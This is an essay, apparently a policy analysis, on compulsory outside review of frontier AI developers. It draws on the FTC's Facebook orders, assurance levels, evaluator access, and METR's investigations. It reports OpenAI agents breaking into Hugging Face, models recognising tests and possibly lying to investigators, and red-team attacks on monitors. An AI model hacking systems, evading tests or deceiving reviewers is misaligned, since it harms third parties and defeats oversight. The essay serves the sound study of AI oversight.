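Most of the later argument has been about the FTC's power to change the order. A federal judge, Randolph Moss, refused to halt the proceeding, and Meta appealed, according to The Record. At a hearing in November 2024, Meta's lawyer told the FTC (2024) that the company vigorously disputed the factual allegations but that the agency could not reopen the order even if they were true. The FTC rejected that argument in January 2025 in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). On 12 November 2026, more than five years after Protiviti's report, Meta was still arguing before a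 federal judge in Washington that only his court had jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

### What transfers to frontier AI

| Feature of the 2019 order | Would it suit frontier AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written programme with named officers | Yes | Developers already have safety frameworks and people responsible for them |
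| Regulator approves the assessor and can see all the evidence | Yes, but only under a statute | Most developers have signed no consent order |
| No finding may rest mainly on management's word | Yes | Logs, stored models and test records give a reviewer other evidence |
| Board committee meets the assessor in private | Yes | The duty concerns how a company is run, whatever it makes |
| Chief executive certifies compliance | Yes, with a duty to inquire | Otherwise the signature may rest on subordinates' assurances |
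| Incident reports within 30 days | Only with a shorter deadline | An agent can cause harm within hours or days |
| Full review every two years | No | Models change too much between reviews |
| Generally accepted professional standards | Not yet | Reviewers have no agreed test of adequate AI safeguards |

The two-year assessment cycle carries over to AI least well. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. The order also gives the assessor 60 days to finish a report and Facebook another ten to submit it, so the oldest evidence would be 26 months old when the regulator read it. The assessor's quarterly meetings and the lists of product decisions would suit AI much better, because a reviewer could see a decision about a new model within months.

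Standards are a harder problem than timing, because they depend on expertise that a legislature cannot create by law. Privacy assessors had long-established principles to work from, such as telling people how a company will use their data, and Google and Facebook were still able to choose easier tests. If an AI law required reviewers only to check a developer against its own framework, the developer would again be setting the test. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want standards that a company cannot change for its own convenience. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, so they have some stake in that model, but the record of the privacy orders supports them on this point. Vague duties are also risky for the regulator. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC data security order against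 the company LabMD because the order lacked specific requirements.

The harm may also come before any review. Cambridge Analytica already had the data by the time PwC reported. To address this, the 2019 order requires privacy reviews before each launch, but Facebook's own staff carry them out. An AI developer could do the same before training a dangerous model or using it internally, and an outside assessor could check a sample of those decisions. The 30-day incident rule would have done little in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI disclosed its models' role 24 days after its first alert. Nobody can recall a powerful model once its weights are public, whereas Facebook could cut off an app's access to data.

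Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator could supervise each one closely, much as the FTC could approve an assessor for one company and write an order around its products. But losing a client would hurt a reviewer that has so few potential ones, and a regulator that receives few reports has little to compare them with. The privacy precedent also offers few cases to compare, because most of what outsiders know about it comes from the Google and Facebook cases.

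Secrecy limited public scrutiny of these orders more than it limited the FTC's. Campaigners had to request copies of the reports and received heavily redacted versions, but under the 2019 order the agency can see everything the assessor saw. AI developers worry that disclosure could help attackers, which is a reason to keep the reviewer's files confidential but not to withhold them from the regulator.

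A settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children shows how outside audits can give the public useful information. Meta and the states choose the auditor together, and the auditor publishes summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026). Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that the auditor also gets broad access to company information and can communicate directly with the states' attorneys general.

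The legal basis is the hardest part to carry over to AI. Google and Facebook accepted outside review to settle accusations against them, while a general AI law would impose it on developers that nobody has accused of anything. A legislature would have to justify the cost by the risk instead of by past misconduct. The White House accord, which has a similar structure, avoids this problem because it is voluntary, but it lacks the penalties of an FTC order.

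### How far the privacy record supports compulsory review

The change from PwC to Protiviti is the best evidence in the privacy record for compulsory review. PwC reported that Facebook's controls worked, under rules that let an assessor base its conclusion on management's claims. Protiviti found many gaps when the 2019 order required the assessor to gather independent evidence and list any gaps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these rules, because the programme, the period and the firm also changed, and the 2019 order set more requirements that Facebook could fail. Still, a regulator learned about weaknesses in a very powerful company through compulsory review, and Protiviti's report arrived before Zuckerberg's first quarterly certificate was due.

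There is much less evidence that review protected anyone. The public record doesn't show how many of the gaps Meta closed or whether users suffered fewer violations as a result. The $5 billion penalty shows that the government can punish a dominant company for breaking an order, but the case followed press reports about Cambridge Analytica, and the assessor's report on that period had been favourable.

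Courts have since imposed larger sums by other routes. The settlement with the states could cost Meta up to $17.1 billion, including about $459 million for claims over Cambridge Analytica, and Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for false statements about privacy. Supporters of self-certification can fairly cite the New Mexico case as proof that a state can punish lies severely without a standing assessor. But the order came years after many of the statements, and that is a long time to wait if a false statement concerns a model that can attack computer systems.

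Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it issued the 2023 proposal, now cites Meta as a warning against letting AI companies police themselves and calls for mandatory testing and independent supervision. Her example is Meta's voluntary self-governance, which began around 2018, so it is stronger evidence against voluntary schemes than for the FTC's assessments.

The privacy record therefore supports compulsory review only if the law also regulates the evidence. A statute that required only an "independent assessment" every two years would repeat the 2012 order, under which Facebook received a favourable report after 87 million people's data had leaked. Reviews modelled on the 2019 order, with much shorter intervals and criteria that the developer does not write, would be more likely to find serious gaps. The statute would also need to set deadlines for the regulator to respond. The FTC had Protiviti's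 first report about ten weeks after the period it covered ended, but the dispute over what to do about it has lasted for years.

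## What a reviewer examines and how deeply

An external review of a governance programme can assess whether the programme exists on paper, whether staff follow it, whether its controls work, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each question needs its own evidence, and a good answer to one proves little about the others. PwC's favourable report on Facebook relied heavily on policies and processes, which could not establish whether users' data was safe.

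### One clause and four questions

Suppose a developer's safety framework has a clause covering models that can break into well-defended systems without human help. The clause requires an automated monitor to check every use of such a model, including use by the company's own staff. It also requires a safety committee to approve the monitor in writing before the model's release.

| Question | Documents | Interviews | Logs | Tests | What the reviewer could still miss |
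|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the programme exist on paper? | The framework and its earlier versions, the monitoring procedure, the committee's terms of reference | The person responsible for the clause | None | None | Staff who ignore the clause or have never read it |
| Do staff follow it? | Dated test results, committee minutes, the written approval | Engineers and committee members, separately | Release records, and records of when the monitor was running | Repeats of some of the company's capability tests | A model that nobody tested or listed |
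| Do its controls work? | The monitor's design, and reports of attacks it missed | The staff who respond to alerts | Alerts and the responses to them | Attacks on the monitor as it runs in the released product | Attacks the reviewer did not think of |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The company's estimate of likely harm, and the limit it has set | Those who accepted the risk, and anyone who objected | Past misuse and near misses | Tests with the safeguards off, to show how much depends on them | Harms that the estimate leaves out |

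Suppose the company's tests show on 3 March that a model has crossed the threshold. The company releases the model on 17 March, and the committee's minutes record approval on 19 March. Each document looks fine alone, but together they show that the company broke its rule. The monitor's records might also show that it covered customers from the first day but staff experiments only from April.

The reviewer must also find out which models the clause should have covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor checks the best-known product and misses a riskier one. Developers keep many versions of their models, including research models and variants for particular customers. A company could therefore have perfect minutes for the model it showed the reviewer while another version ran with no monitor. The reviewer should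 choose which models to examine, starting from the company's records of its computer use.

To find out whether the monitor works, the reviewer has to attack it. Suppose it catches all 300 attacks in a varied test. A monitor that misses one attack in a hundred would still pass that test about 5% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times), so the result shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1%. This applies only to attacks like those in the test, and real attackers change their methods until something gets through. The result also stops applying if the company later relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

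A 1% miss rate could be trivial or intolerable, depending on how many people attack and what a successful attack lets them do. The reviewer can say whether the remaining risk is acceptable only by comparing it with a limit set by the company or the law. Without such a limit, the reviewer has to decide how much danger the public should bear, which nobody has authorised it to do. The FRONTIER Act would require this kind of judgement for very large developers. A reviewer who checked only procedural compliance would look at the dates in the minutes but not at the miss rate.

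### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers of the same question can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers of a report know how much evidence supports it.

| Level | Time | Access | Example of a conclusion it permits | What it cannot rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
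| Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | The reviewer reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; secret models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
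| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

In the invented case, a reviewer giving limited assurance could spend three weeks attacking the monitor and report that it found no easy way past. The reviewer would largely take the company's word about the committee's approval, and would check the dates and repeat some of the capability tests only at moderate assurance or above. Ruling out a second, unmonitored model above the threshold would require high assurance.

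Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for all frontier AI and, soon, moderate assurance for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought moderate assurance could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered high assurance very difficult at best and very high assurance infeasible. So if a statute required proof that a developer was hiding nothing, nobody could carry out the review.

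Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. If they are roughly right, a moderate review would cost a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold about 0.2% of its yearly revenue, compared with 5% for one with revenue of $20 million. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from compulsory audits, though the paper states that contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

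Readers can infer little from the name of an assurance level unless they know what evidence supports it. Accountants already distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance, and PwC claimed reasonable assurance for Facebook while using criteria that Facebook's managers had written. A law that adopts assurance levels should therefore define each by the access and tests it requires. Brundage and colleagues also want each report to list what the reviewer left out and why, including any refusal of access.

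### Giving reviewers access

The evidence reviewers need varies in how much damage a leak could do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides it into four kinds. Organisation charts, policies and board minutes are the least sensitive, and show who was responsible for a decision. Written procedures and system designs show how a control should operate, but could also help an attacker bypass it. Interviews and incident records show what staff do under pressure, including the shortcuts they take. Technical material, such as logs, detailed test results and a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), is the most sensitive.

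The security objection to external review is strongest when the reviewer wants to test controls. A reviewer who compares the date of an approval with the date of a release does not need the model's weights. The company may want a confidentiality agreement before it hands over committee minutes, but auditors and lawyers routinely work under such agreements.

For deeper testing, the most detailed study of the risks comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They drew on consultations and three workshops with developers, evaluators, security specialists and others, and describe three levels of access to a closed model:

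- With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model requests and sees its answers, with only basic documentation.
- Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, more detailed documents about its training and safeguards, and the ability to train it further.
- White-box access opens everything, including the weights, the training data and the company's internal test findings.

Hurel and colleagues find some risk at every level of access. Even with black-box access, someone could ask a model enough questions to train a partial copy on the answers. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. They consider evaluation results less dangerous overall but rate their risk of accidental exposure as high. A programme reviewer would want those results, which can reveal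 a model's known weaknesses. After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, the full model leaked onto a public file-sharing network.

Under the proposed safeguards, the developer would keep the model weights in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an evaluator can work with them without taking a copy, and would make login credentials expire automatically. The developer and evaluator would jointly vet staff, record and review sessions, destroy data afterwards and report any breach. The evaluator would have to pass a security assessment before receiving access.

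These are proposals, and Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for granting access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", but leaves the phrase open to interpretation. The risk ratings are also provisional and cover outsiders who test closed models. Incident files and internal messages can be just as revealing, so a reviewer of a whole governance programme would need similar rules for them.

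Developers have tried several compromises. OpenAI gave Apollo Research temporary access to two models' hidden reasoning and limited how many queries it could make. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and directly inspected little of the most sensitive evidence. This arrangement protects secrets but makes the reviewer depend on the company's word. The FTC's 2019 order on Facebook forbade findings based mainly on the company's word. A more ambitious method uses secure enclaves to hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have taken part in trials, but only on small systems outside normal production, according to Brundage and colleagues.

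Developers face pressure to give reviewers more access. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a RUSI event in May concluded that querying a model from outside was no longer enough for the most advanced systems, partly because models may recognise tests. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. A law could require the reviewer to list every refusal and state which conclusion it weakens. The regulator could then judge whether security was the real reason for each refusal.

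### A yearly review in a year of releases

In other industries, the professional norm is to audit high-risk areas about once a year. Major AI models appeared roughly every 110 days on a 2024 estimate, so about three would come out between annual reviews. To take OpenAI's record in 2026 as an example, suppose a reviewer had finished an annual review of the company on 31 January that year.

| Date | Event at OpenAI | Days since the imagined review |
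|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Releases GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert before the Hugging Face breach | 147 |
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra | 188 |
| 1 September | Confirms the Critical level | 213 |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | 215 |
| 31 January 2027 | The next annual review is due | 365 |

The next review would come 150 days after Astra's release. But a reviewer in January could still have raised the ambiguous row in the Preparedness Framework and the handling of internal alerts before either caused trouble. Fixed dates suit parts of a programme that change slowly, such as rules, responsibilities and incident procedures. They also make it harder for a company to postpone a review until a convenient moment.

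An event-triggered review starts after an important change, such as a release, a serious incident or a finding that a model has crossed a threshold. The 27 days between the 7 August announcement and Astra's release might be enough for limited assurance, but moderate assurance takes months. Even the "rapid assurance" that some organisations use for urgent problems takes six to eight weeks, so a review that started on 7 August would have ended between 18 September and 2 October. Either the release would have had to wait, which brings the scheme close to licensing, or the reviewer would have had to know the company well already.

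Triggers for a new review also cause disputes. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how large a change in capability should require one, and a developer left to decide could call a substantial change minor. A list of easily identified events would be harder to evade, even if it sometimes caused an unnecessary review. It could include every release of a model with a new name, every change to the safety framework and every incident that affects an outside organisation.

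In a continuous review, software sends the reviewer evidence as the company works. It could report that someone had switched off the monitor, or that the released model no longer matched the version the reviewer tested. Of the three methods, only this one could have shown an outsider the 27 June alert on the same day. But OpenAI had the alert and failed to act on it. The data helps only if the reviewer has people to read it and a duty to tell someone who can intervene. Continuous review also sends sensitive information outside the company, and the monitoring software itself needs checking.

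Brundage and colleagues would combine all three: a deep review of the parts that change slowly once or twice a year, extra reviews after major events, and automated checks on whatever changes daily. Reviewers would state which model version and safeguards each conclusion covered, and the conclusion would lapse if these changed materially. In the imagined case, the January report would still have been good evidence in September about how OpenAI's committees worked, but no reader could have taken it as an assessment of Astra.

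### What internal audit can add

Between outside reviews, a company can use an internal audit team to check its controls. The team reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* includes a sample plan that allots 100 days to the company's tests for dangerous cyber capability, 100 to the filters that block harmful output and 80 to its response to incidents. An outside reviewer who visits for three weeks could not examine as much.

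Internal auditors also work within the company's security systems, so the company can show them material that it would hesitate to send elsewhere. They can find problems early enough to preserve evidence. In one of the paper's invented findings, the company deleted records of conversations on its normal schedule before anyone could investigate an incident. If an internal auditor caught this in spring, an outside reviewer who arrived in winter would still have the later records to examine.

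Employees may hesitate to criticise the company, however, and some may have helped build the controls they now check. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by itself. The internal audit paper describes advantages of having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. This adds expertise, but the company still runs the process.

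An external reviewer can use internal audit reports to decide where to look, then repeat the tests that its own conclusion depends on. If it only reads the reports, it is relying on management's word again. The reviewer can also compare what the auditors told the board with what the company told the public, which requires no technical skill.

### Reviewing a company against its own promises

Opponents of compulsory review can object that reviewers have no agreed standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues, who want such audits, acknowledge that no set of criteria for frontier AI is both widely accepted and detailed enough. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same monitor was adequate, with no published rule to settle the question. The developer could not know in advance what would satisfy them, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a review was too lenient.

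Even without an international standard, a reviewer can begin with the company's own commitments, which Brundage and colleagues list among the possible sources of criteria. If a framework requires a monitor to check every use of a model, for example, the reviewer can report a use that went unchecked. How much a reviewer can assess this way depends on what developers have promised.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked the results. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while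 Cohere came last with 8%.

| Area | Median score | Score for a framework that combined the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks and who oversees | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, so an outside reviewer there might find no internal reports to build on. The scores cover only what companies promise in their frameworks, though, so a company that scored 0% could still have an audit team. The scores can also overstate external audit, because a developer can earn credit for promising one and then choose an auditor who lacks the skill or independence to do it properly.

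The totals are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. The scoring also required judgement. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, for example, while another assessment that looked beyond the frameworks gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

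Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, so the 34% score does not describe the current policy. They also left out the less comprehensive framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law.

As under the early privacy orders, a company reviewed against its own commitments sets its own test, and it can make that test easier later. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. A reviewer can limit this weakness by comparing each new version with the last and reporting what the company removed. The reviewer can also report clauses that are too vague to check, which gives the company a reason to rewrite them.

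The larger concession concerns whether the remaining risk is acceptable. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, so their frameworks rarely contain a limit that a reviewer could apply. A legislature could take the strongest clause any developer has adopted on each subject and make it the minimum for all of them. That would work fairly well for governance, where the best existing practices together score 75%. In risk analysis they reach only 39%, so the legislature would have to set the limits itself or settle for reviews that check whether developers keep their promises.

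## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the reviewer

A reviewer with full access and clear criteria can still write a lenient report if it depends on the company it examines. A reviewer is independent to the extent that the company cannot reward or punish it for its conclusions. The company can gain influence over a reviewer in six ways, and a reviewer may be exposed to only some of them.

| Part of independence | What to find out | How a developer could gain influence |
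|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who picks the reviewer | It picks the one with the mildest record |
| Payment | Who pays, and who sets the fee | It pays too little for thorough tests, or so much that the reviewer fears losing the work |
| Dismissal | Who can end the work or refuse to renew it | It replaces a reviewer after a harsh report |
| Other business | What else the reviewer sells to the developer or receives from it | It offers consulting work or free computing |
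| Career moves | Whether staff move between the two | It hires reviewers who made a good impression |
| Publication | Who decides what outsiders can read | It delays or deletes the worst finding |

Depending on a developer for income can bias even an honest reviewer. Suppose a reviewer who earns a third of her income from one developer finds 20 shortcomings. Eight are plainly serious, and she could fairly call each of the other 12 either serious or minor. If she called about half of those 12 serious, she would report about 14 serious problems. If her wish to keep the client led her to call only about a quarter of them serious, she would report about 11. Every sentence in the milder report would be true, and she could defend each decision. Only someone who compared many of her reports with another reviewer's would notice the bias.

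Unpaid reviewers can feel the same pressure, because they need the company's permission to return. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI evaluators, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

### The Gujarat experiment

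The best evidence on what happens when a client loses this influence comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant traditionally hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in two heavily polluted regions. In each region, half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

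1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks, but the visits were unannounced.
4. At the start of the second year, auditors learned that their pay would depend on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

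The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies back-checked a random sample of them too, so the researchers could compare how truthful auditors were under each system.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably looked less suspicious than a very clean result. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found that those under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

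Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

The old system's accreditation and rotation rules achieved little while plants could still shop for a cheap, favourable report. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. This was often less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

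Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat's auditors often reported outright false numbers, so a similar reform might have a smaller effect on AI reviewers whose main fault is a slight bias.

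### What a small market could copy

Paying reviewers centrally and taking the choice of reviewer away from the developer would both work with any number of reviewers, though a lottery makes less sense with only three reviewers and five developers. A regulator could instead assign the reviewers, after excluding any with a conflict of interest.

Back-checks would have to cover individual findings instead of whole reviews. With five reviews a year, a 20% sample would leave four reviews unchecked. But if each review contained 50 test results, a second team could repeat ten of the tests from every review. If a reviewer had misreported five of the 50 results, there would be about a 69% chance that the sample included at least one of them.

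A second team can repeat a test, but it can only offer a second opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Paying reviewers for accuracy would therefore suit tests much better than judgements. A reviewer paid for matching another team's opinion would have a reason to guess what that team would say.

The threat of losing accreditation is also weaker in a small market, because a regulator with only three qualified reviewers can hardly do without one. Gujarat's plants presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on more reliable reports. An AI developer would have less reason to change if nobody could act on a reviewer's findings.

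### The reviewers available in 2026

METR is the outside reviewer with the closest access to a frontier developer. It accepts no money from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations, refusing any made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It also earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in donation commitments over the six months to August 2026. Skilled people are scarcer than money, and METR's website lists 25 technical staff in addition to its leaders.

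Between March and early November 2026, METR published at least ten assessments made with developers' cooperation. Six concerned only Anthropic and three only OpenAI. The other, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information.

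METR relies on donations rather than fees, but it still has ties that could bias its reviews. Developers give it large amounts of free computing, and METR's *Featured Research* says it has advised them on their safety policies. If it later reviewed one of those policies, it would partly be judging its own advice. A developer could also worry that METR is biased against it, because some donors may give out of fear that people will lose control of AI.

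Other reviewers, such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Irregular, cover narrower subjects. SecureBio works on biological risk. Faculty belongs to the consulting company Accenture, so it is more likely than a nonprofit to have other business with a developer. A full review may also need experts in privacy, mental health and physical safety, according to Center for Democracy and Technology guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers fill such gaps by subcontracting and forming consortia.

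More reviewers would not help much if developers kept restricting what they could see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. In autumn 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories want companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose conflicts of interest and try to reduce them. They also suggest that each company admit several groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff.

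### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators to work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

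Those terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Unlike METR, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. Those conditions cover financial ties but not who chooses the evaluator, and Anthropic chose METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fails on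 appointment, because a regulator places its inspectors in a bank, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

It also needs more reviewers than are available. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Yet six people are almost a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. Reviewing four developers with six people each would take 24 and leave METR almost nobody for other work.

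OpenAI had done less by early November. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR announced on 22 October that the two had found several new weaknesses. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and said it would soon announce continuing work with outside organisations. A METR employee had carried out a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March.

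### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The largest known test of METR's independence came in the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for an analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The terms are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

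OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. All seven concerned the agents and the test they were taking. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but it did not examine why OpenAI failed to act on the alert of 27 June. The investigation was independent in many ways, but it did not review the governance programme.

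METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed AI because there were far too many records for three people to read. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the breach. METR found errors in the model's work and admits that it might not have noticed if the model had lied. A ban on payments from developers would not remove this kind of dependence. A regulator could reduce it by giving reviewers computing power and models from another source, if the developer's security rules allowed that.

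The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. They could not question the internal model mainly responsible or search OpenAI's systems directly. The original plan allowed only two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much more data after METR pointed out gaps. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to the transcripts, and estimated that it had just over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

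OpenAI could redact any private information and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The published findings were embarrassing for OpenAI because they showed that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

But METR also acknowledges a pressure much like the one on the reviewer who found 20 shortcomings. METR depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Its admission shows that a reviewer that refuses fees is still not independent if companies can decide whether to let it in again.

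### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also influence a review through the employees who speak to the reviewer. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on the company's own inquiry.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost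 a year earlier and had opened a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and believe OpenAI dismissed them for other reasons.

OpenAI says it dismissed them because an internal investigation found they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and it denies punishing them for raising safety concerns. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation, as the suspected source of a press leak. Greenblatt denies it. Some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved for this purpose, but the company said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.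 The commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and employees are not entitled to tell a reviewer everything. But the dismissals could discourage cooperation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Employees who do not know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid all such conversations.

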